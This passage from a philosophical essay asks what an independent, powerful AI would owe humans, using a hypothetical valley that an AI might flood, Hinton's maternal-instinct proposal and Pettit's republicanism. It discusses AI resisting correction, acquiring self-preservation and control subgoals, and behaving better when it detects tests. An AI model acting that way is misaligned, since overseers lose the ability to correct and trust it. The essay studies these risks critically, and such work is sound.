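An AI could depend on human work in general without depending on any particular humans. Mohseni shows that if several groups can supply the same thing, the AI can play them off against each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group would have leverage only if it acted together with the others or controlled something that nobody else could supply.

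In one of his examples, 5% of people control the computing that the AI relies on. They stay above their old level without any care from the AI until its independence reaches 0.92. The other 95% need a care level of 0.81 to keep up theirs when the AI is only half independent. This gap comes from his assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict, which are plausible if the AI can easily replace any one of them. So even if a chip manufacturer's owners still have leverage, nearly everybody else may have none.

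The same problem can arise with an AI that has no goals of its own and does exactly what its owners say. Jan Kulveit and coauthors argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states, economies and cultures have served people's interests partly because they relied on people's work and thought. In Mohseni's summary, they expect automation to end this reliance. A government that needs soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to keep them healthy and listen to their complaints, even if its ministers do not care about them. It would have less reason to do so if machines did the fighting and a few AI companies paid most of the tax.

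Oil states provide some evidence for this. Mohseni cites the political scientist Michael Ross's finding that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. But this dependence is only part of the explanation. Many countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people with severe disabilities, who will never pay back what they receive. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. People can build protections that outlast the need for someone's labour, though voters who still had leverage built most of the ones that exist.

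Some people would rely on law to do the same for humans living with AI. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that a law all parties accept matters most, and that under it humans could live on income from what they own. Mohseni doubts that this escapes the problem. The contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose give an AI a reason to keep trading only while it gains more from trade than from breaking the rules. If the law still holds after that, something must be enforcing it. The enforcer might be another AI, whose care for humans then matters, or a constraint inside the first AI, which is a way of aligning it with people. This reply is strong if AIs are far more powerful than every human institution, but weaker if many AIs of similar strength need the same courts to settle disputes with each other and would find it risky to deny humans the protection of the rules.

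### Barnett's reply

Needing someone can also be a reason to mistreat them. The farmers who forced D to work would have left him alone if they had owned a tractor. Matthew Barnett argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni reports a version of the argument in which satisfying people takes few resources, so an AI with limited goals would lose little by letting them live well.

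Mohseni largely accepts this for an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything from humans. If talks fail, humans lose nothing and carry on as before, as in the third row of the table. The relationship is no longer a mutualism, but nobody is worse off because it ended. Barnett's argument is also a good answer to anyone who hopes to protect people by keeping AI dependent on them, since Thompson's autocrat takes a large part of what its subjects make precisely because it depends on them.

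But the AI could make people poorer without attacking them. It might outbid them for land and electricity. Even the economist Noah Smith, who thinks comparative advantage could preserve well-paid jobs for most people, makes an exception for this case. He says that if energy can be turned into more computing, it could be profitable to starve humans to make more AI. People harm hares in a similar way when they plough up a meadow, although they want nothing from the hares.

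People may also want to be able to correct the AI when it makes a mistake, and generous supplies of food and energy would not give them that. Correction would sometimes change what the AI was trying to do, so an AI that supported humans only because doing so took few resources would have a reason to resist it. Mohseni shows that an AI would have to care about humans somewhat to accept correction, even if its goals were limited, and would have to care more the better the correction worked. A person who only wants to be fed can therefore take more comfort from Barnett's argument than one who also wants to be able to correct the AI.

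## An AI that needs nothing from humans

Suppose AI systems come to run their own mines, power stations and chip factories, and nothing people do can harm them. People could still talk to them but would have nothing to sell them or threaten them with. People would then be in the position of Hume's imaginary creatures, who were rational but too weak to make anyone feel their resentment.

Suppose also that one of these AIs wants to flood a valley where 2,000 people live, because the water would cool its computers. It could build cooling towers elsewhere, at a higher cost. Whether it spares the valley depends on what it cares about, and each view of moral claims would give it different advice. (It might hold no moral view at all, in which case it would presumably flood the valley.)

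A contractarian AI would owe the villagers nothing. It might agree with other AIs to leave each other's reservoirs alone, but it would gain nothing from an agreement with the villagers and would have to give up a reservoir. Gauthier's proviso would forbid the flood if it covered everyone, but it covers only people whose willing cooperation the stronger party needs, and this AI needs nothing from the villagers. Their best hope would be another AI that was fond of them and had something to offer on their behalf, as Bob did for his dog Rosko.

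Fear of how a stronger successor would treat it might also restrain a self-interested AI. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that an AI may expect a stronger AI to succeed it one day, and so treat humans as it hopes its successor will treat it. He calls this "recurprocity" and gives it high confidence, though he says his confidence levels are subjective and he has no empirical evidence. I am less confident, because the successor would gain nothing by rewarding a predecessor it no longer needed. People have always had the same reason to treat hens well, since a stronger species might appear one day, but this has done very little to improve how they treat them.

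### What an AI might owe its makers

An AI that believed in fair return would have to consider what humans had given it, which could be nearly everything, since they designed it, built its first computers and wrote the text it learned from. But it never asked for any of this, so Nozick's objection about unrequested books applies fairly well. Its makers also supplied electricity for their own reasons, as a farmer does when he feeds his hens. If the feed does not settle the farmer's debt for the eggs, the electricity may not put the AI in debt to its makers either. An AI that had suffered during its training might even conclude that humans owed it something.

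Van Belle doubts that an AI would favour the people who created it. He thinks people came to care for their parents in societies where the old passed on useful knowledge, and that an artificial being would have no such reason to care for its creators. But gratitude need not depend on family feeling, since a pupil can owe something to a teacher who taught her only for the salary.

Even a grateful AI might owe less than people hope, because debts can be paid off. Suppose it decides that humans spent $10 trillion on creating it, and gives them back ten times as much. Divided among 8 billion people, that is $12,500 each. The AI would then owe them nothing more on grounds of reciprocity, and those grounds would no longer stop it from flooding the valley. It might also pay only those who had contributed, which would exclude the valley's youngest children, who have written nothing that could be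 used to train an AI.

### Reasons the villagers could reject

A contractualist AI would have to act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and its strength would not count in its favour. The villagers would lose their homes to the reservoir, whereas the AI could build cooling towers instead at extra cost. Unless that extra cost matters a great deal, the villagers have the stronger objection, and the AI must leave the valley alone or offer terms they could accept.

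The villagers can understand the AI's reasons and answer them, whereas a gazelle needs a trustee to object for it. The villagers may also know things the AI has overlooked, such as where their grandparents are buried.

However, the AI might set the standard for reasoning at its own level and regard human arguments much as people regard a toddler's. Contractualists can plausibly answer that a modest ability to reason is enough and that more of it brings no extra rights. Nobody thinks a logician may flood the home of someone who is bad at logic. But people settled on this answer when they were the best reasoners, and the AI would also have to find it convincing.

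The AI could also apply Scanlon's contractualist test without ever consulting the villagers, if it were sure of the answer. The test depends on what people could reasonably reject, not on what they actually reject.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) offer a way to decide when to consult people in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They have in mind ordinary AI systems, such as self-driving cars and lending algorithms, which already make decisions that affect people who want different things. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Since they can't, an AI should choose the best approximation that its resources allow. It can bring real people together, as a citizens' assembly does, or simulate a negotiation using a model of each person. It can also ask what would happen if everyone followed a given rule. Applying a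 rule that people have already settled takes the fewest resources.

In one version of the proposal, the AI measures the mutual benefit of an arrangement by multiplying the parties' gains together, as in Nash's rule. It then picks the method with the highest expected score, after a deduction for the time, computing and effort each method takes. The table shows invented figures for an AI that shares out water between two villages.

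| Method | Gain to each village | Mutual benefit | Cost of method | Score | Score if gains were ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply an existing rule | 4 and 4 | 16 | 1 | 15 | 1,599 |
| Simulate a negotiation | 6 and 5 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 2,995 |
| Have the villages negotiate | 6 and 6 | 36 | 15 | 21 | 3,585 |

When the gains are small, the AI does best to simulate the negotiation. If they are ten times larger and the costs stay the same, it should let the villagers negotiate for themselves. This seems a sensible policy for an AI settling other people's disputes.

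Levine and colleagues' theory works much less well when the AI is a party to the dispute and needs nothing from the other side. In their account, self-interested parties join a contract because each expects to do better than by going it alone. Despite the theory's name, this is closer to contractarianism. An AI that can take the valley would do worse under any agreement that left the valley to the villagers, so no such agreement benefits both sides. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of coercion, which would stop the AI from frightening the villagers into signing one. But the AI could still take the valley without an agreement. In a note, they allow that other standards, including Scanlon's, could replace mutual benefit. Anyone who wanted the theory to protect people from an independent AI would have to adopt another standard.

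### Artificial citizens

So far we have considered an AI deciding what it owes humans, but not what humans owe the AI. Rawls thought of justice as something citizens owe each other, and *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) argues that an AI could in principle be such a citizen even if it felt nothing.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar rely on Rawls's later book, *Political Liberalism*, which bases full and equal membership of society on the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of one's own good. Rawls had already used these capacities in *A Theory of Justice*, and he calls them the two moral powers. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires feelings. They also think it would be a mistake to add sentience as a further condition, because Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite their disagreements about religion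 and metaphysics, and people disagree deeply about consciousness.

They consider four responses. Philosophers could revise Rawls's account to require sentience, reject it, extend it so that AI persons have the same rights and duties as humans, or accept AI persons but rethink what persons owe each other. They tentatively prefer the last, because AI persons would differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to continue existing and why they would cooperate. For example, one vote per person would be a poor rule if an AI citizen could make a million copies of itself the night before an election.

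The proposal also appeals to humans, because an AI with a real sense of justice would want to offer the villagers, as its fellow citizens, fair terms even though it gained nothing from them. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not believe that any current AI has the two powers, or that future ones will acquire them unless someone deliberately builds them in. Rawls was also describing people who need each other's cooperation, and it is far from clear what fair cooperation would mean with a citizen who needs no one.

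Taken literally, the account also excludes some humans. *A Theory of Justice* left open whether the two powers were necessary for full membership, but *Political Liberalism* makes them necessary as well as sufficient. An AI without feelings could then be a full member of society while Sesha Kittay was not. A sentientist would say this is backwards, because only Sesha has anything to lose.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply to sentientists that persons deserve more than good feelings. They argue that even if AI systems are sentient, people would probably wrong them by treating them as merely sentient. By the same reasoning, an AI that kept the villagers comfortable but took no interest in what they thought about their valley would probably wrong them too.

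### What else a sentientist AI would weigh

A sentientist AI would count the villagers' distress at losing their homes, and would count Sesha's or a baby's distress in the same way, without needing gratitude or agreement from any of them. Of the four views, sentientism covers the most people and requires the least argument to do so.

A sentientist AI would also count the suffering of other animals. According to *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), people slaughter more than 70 billion land animals on farms and kill over 100 billion farmed fish each year. The AI might well stop this. It would then be protecting animals from humans, roughly as New Zealanders protect animals from the stoats that eat them. Humans could hope for gentler treatment than the stoats get, because they can live on other food and the AI could presumably supply it. Even a vegetarian who welcomed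 the change might be uneasy that the AI had made it without consulting her.

A larger danger is that some beings might get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call them super-beneficiaries. A digital mind might be one if it felt more intensely than a person, lived faster or needed less energy. Nozick had earlier imagined a "utility monster" that turned resources into pleasure so efficiently that utilitarians would have to give it everything.

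Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources, and that each produces 1 unit of well-being in human hands and 1,000 in the hands of a digital mind. If humans have everything, the total is 10,000. If digital minds have everything, it is 10 million. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, reports that Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries, like the digital minds in this example, get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Humans would then keep one unit, and the total would be 9,999,001, almost the maximum.

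Humans might do very well under this compromise. If digital minds made the world a million times richer, a 0.01% share would be a hundred times what people have now. But an AI that only maximized total well-being could still raise the total by 999 by taking the last unit from humans. The compromise therefore needs a justification other than total well-being, such as a promise, a right or doubt about whether the digital minds feel anything.

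Hendrycks thinks that people sympathetic to utilitarianism have too much influence in AI companies, and that some might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch's guess that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. Hendrycks accepts that the leading figures he names may not endorse extinction, but says, with little evidence, that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. A utilitarian has good reasons to choose the humans, since an AI that took over might not care about anyone's well-being and might have none of its own. Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi, who study consciousness, argued in October 2026 that existing AI systems are not conscious, as IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026)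 reported.

Hendrycks relies heavily on how appalling the conclusion sounds. Most people do find it appalling, but an impartial rule is bound to sound worse to whoever loses by it, and slave owners would also have disliked being told to count everyone equally. He instead recommends Eigenism, which weights each individual's concern for others by how closely connected they are. This may suit a parent, but he suggests it for AIs, and an Eigenist AI might feel much closer to a million copies of itself than to the people in the valley.

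Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways a being might matter more than a human. It might have far more of something that already counts, such as happiness or rationality. It might have some valuable capacity that humans cannot conceive of, as a sea turtle cannot conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might be impossible to count as a definite number of individuals. If a being can split into a hundred copies and later merge again, equal consideration for each individual doesn't make clear how much consideration it should get.

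Schwitzgebel also gives the best reply to the first of these. People who are more rational than others, or feel joy and misery more keenly, do not have higher moral status. There seems to be a threshold above which everyone is equal, and a superhuman being might be far above it. He notes two possible exceptions. The gap might be so large that it is a difference in kind, or the being might have equal status but so much more at stake that its interests would usually take priority in practice. The reply would be harder to defend on Kagan's graded view of moral status, in which mental sophistication already raises a being's status above a lobster's or a dog's.

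Sentientists can also reply that sentience determines who counts, and that they don't have to add up welfare to decide what to do. A sentientist can hold that people in the valley have a right to their homes, which nobody may override merely to make someone else happier. She can also deny that anyone has a duty to create blissful minds, since a mind that never exists misses nothing, as Salt said of the pig, but that reply no longer applies once the minds exist. Giving suffering priority over pleasure doesn't help either, because a digital mind that can feel a thousand times as much bliss might also feel a thousand times as much pain. Rights protect the villagers best, but a sentientist AI would have to accept them in addition to the view that sentience determines who counts.

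### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to give AI a lasting concern for people, whatever else it values. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that smart AI agents would quickly acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, as Fortune (2025) reported. He did not think people could keep such agents submissive. He proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, because the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, as Harrison Dupré quotes him in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*.

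He has repeated the idea several times since. At a conference in Toronto, he said that AIs should care more about people than about themselves, and that only AIs like this could protect people from rogue ones. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit.

In October 2026 he returned to it at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife. He said that people think they are more intelligent than chickens and therefore do not consider chickens worthy of rights (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*). In a panel discussion, according to ABC Color, he questioned whether intelligence should decide who deserves more rights at all, given that humans may soon not be the most intelligent. This is a good argument against anyone who excludes chickens for being stupid, because if that reason is fair, a cleverer AI could use it against them.

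Hinton also responds to the worry that an AI able to rewrite its own code would delete its concern for people. He replies that a mother woken by her baby may wish she could sleep, but she doesn't wish to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. The reasoning is sound, since an agent will judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. But for the same reason, an AI that mistakenly cared about something slightly different from human well-being, such as how often people smile, would guard that goal just as firmly. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that Hinton himself asked whether the protective drive could last in systems that change their own code.

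The most obvious objection is that nobody knows how to build such an AI. IBTimes UK points out that researchers have no reliable way to make a superintelligent system put people's safety first, and Hinton has admitted that the technical details are unclear. It would also be hard to tell whether anyone had succeeded. Hinton warns of a "Volkswagen effect", in which an AI behaves better than usual when it notices that people are testing it. The name refers to the cars that ran more cleanly during emissions tests.

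Harrison Dupré doubts that maternal instinct exists. She cites research suggesting that mothers often learn to bond with their babies over time, and notes that many women feel no immediate connection. This is a fair criticism of the term, but a weaker objection to Hinton's proposal, which requires only that some strong beings reliably look after weak ones. If mothers learn to do so, an AI might learn too.

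She reports a remark by Hinton that is more troubling for him. He said mothers also come under social pressure to care for their babies. A mother has relatives, neighbours and a health visitor who are about as strong as she is, and any of them might step in if she neglected her child. An AI without equals would answer to nobody, so its care would have to be better than a mother's to be as reliable.

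Babies also grow up. Parents look after a child partly so that she will eventually manage without them, and within twenty years or so she can argue with them, move out and perhaps look after them in turn. On one of his slides in Toronto, Hinton hoped that AI would want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". People in the care of such an AI would never outgrow it. They would be more like Sesha, who is permanently dependent but has a good life. However, they would lack the protection Sesha has from bad carers, whom her parents can dismiss and the police can arrest.

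The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li was not convinced by Hinton's idea either, according to zhangxinyue (2025). She has called instead for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

### Language models and farm animals

Hinton's chicken example raises the possibility that AI will learn from people how more intelligent beings treat less intelligent ones. Today's language models learn from human writing, which includes a lot about eating chickens. Jotautaitė and colleagues tested whether the models' answers reflect a bias against animals, especially farmed animals.

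They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models they later tested, to write short conversational statements, such as ones about enjoying goose liver or a new pigskin jacket. After three rounds of human checking, they had 1,003 statements, all of which they classed as speciesist, meaning that the statement discriminates against an animal because of its species. They then asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. The models condemned 49% of the statements about fur and 28% of those about meat, which roughly matches the division in Western opinion.

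In a second test, the researchers gave seven models questionnaires that psychologists had given to people. On a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher score means more speciesist attitudes, Americans had averaged about 3.6 and the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. But when asked which of two sinking boats to save, the models nearly always chose a single human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. They preferred humans more strongly than American adults did, and far more strongly than children aged five to nine did.

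The researchers also described a human and a chimpanzee who were both dying, with only enough medicine for one. When the two had equal mental abilities, every model was neutral. When the chimpanzee had greater abilities, five of the seven models favoured the chimpanzee and the other two stayed neutral. People had favoured the human in every case.

In the last test, four models continued phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. The continuations accepted this 59.4% of the time on average when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but included objections 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin.

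The study gives fairly good evidence that these models had absorbed common attitudes to farm animals. It covered only English-language statements about Western practices, and developers have since replaced most of the models. The researchers also warn that small changes in wording may affect the answers, and that a model may recognise a test and adjust its answers.

It reveals very little about how AI would treat humans, because the models were answering questions about third parties and had nothing at stake. A model that copies human attitudes will favour humans, as these did in the boats, because humans wrote the text it learned from. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models were responding to mental capacity rather than species. If an AI applied that standard to itself, it would put itself first. But the medicine question drew attention to mental capacity and gave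 little other information, so the answers may show only that the models used what they were given. To learn more, researchers would have to give an AI something to gain from treating people badly, without letting it know it was being tested.

### The kind master

Suppose Hinton's plan works, and the AI cares about the villagers, does not flood their valley and cures their diseases. They are its beneficiaries, and it is reasonable to ask what they have to complain about.

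The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has spent much of his career on a similar question. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could hurt him at any time and the slave could not stop him. Pettit calls this domination, meaning the power to interfere in someone's choices without being answerable to them. Even if the master never interferes, the slave has to watch his moods and keep him happy. Pettit later used the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her do almost anything she wants, but law and custom give him the last word, and she secretly eats the macaroons he has forbidden.

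The villagers would lack several things that free people usually have. They would have no say that the AI had to heed. They could petition it, as a baby does by crying, and it might respond every time, but only because it was disposed to. They also couldn't escape its power, since moving to another valley would leave them under the same AI and founding a colony on Mars would presumably require its help. Nothing would protect them if it changed its mind.

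A change of mind would matter even if it were unlikely. If there is a 1% chance each year that the AI will stop caring, the chance that its care lasts seventy years is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, the chance that it lasts is over 99%. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, argue that having a master makes a person less free only to the extent that the master is likely to interfere with her, so a master who is certain never to interfere takes away none of her freedom. If they are right, the villagers should worry about the AI's reliability rather than its power as such.

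Pettit would say that this leaves something out, and I think he is partly right. A person who is safe only because someone else is good-natured has to accept that other person's judgement as final. The AI might believe that the villagers would be happier in a city, and move them there out of kindness. Giving them a say would let them correct the AI and help it find out what was good for them, since people know some things about their own lives that nobody else does, however clever.

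*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) raises a similar worry by proposing the Shepherd Test, a test of whether a powerful AI relates to weaker agents as humans relate to animals. The AI should care for the weaker agents, control them, use them for its own ends, and be able to justify what it does. One suggested setting is a house where a capable robot lives with a simple cleaning robot, a faulty toy and a simulated pet. Researchers would reward the capable robot only for how well the household runs, and watch how it treats the others.

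Bouneffouf and colleagues say that an AI that passed their test would recognize the danger of "domesticating" humans, for example by manipulating what they want, and avoid it. Their formal criterion doesn't support this. To pass, an AI has to score well above 0.5 out of 1 for using others, controlling them and protecting itself, while its score for care need only fall within a certain range. The test does not score its ability to justify its conduct. A competent sheep farmer would meet the same criterion in dealing with sheep. The test might identify an AI that was capable of domesticating people, but passing it would not show that the AI would avoid doing so.

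One can argue against Pettit that good care may be worth more than having a say. Surgical patients are usually glad to be put under anaesthetic, even though it places them entirely in the surgeon's power. Sesha's life goes well because of how others care for her, and a vote would add little to it. Even in a democracy, one vote among millions rarely decides anything. A mother whose child is dying of leukaemia would surely give up her vote for a cure, and it would be strange to tell her that she had made a mistake.

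The argument works well for people in great need, but it compares receiving good care with having a say that makes little difference. The surgeon's patient chose the operation and can sue if it goes badly. One vote does little, but elections give governments a reason to be careful with everyone. The villagers in the valley would give up both the vote and any prospect of getting it back.

A caring AI that understood this could let the villagers decide some things for themselves, such as whether to have a reservoir. It could keep to their decisions for centuries, but it could also stop, so their say would also depend on its kindness. Several AIs that watched each other might be more reliable, if at least some of them took the villagers' side. An AI's designers could also try to make its respect for human decisions permanent before it became independent. People would then have had a say once,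 through whoever wrote the rules, and their grandchildren would have to live with those rules, including any mistakes, with no way to change them.
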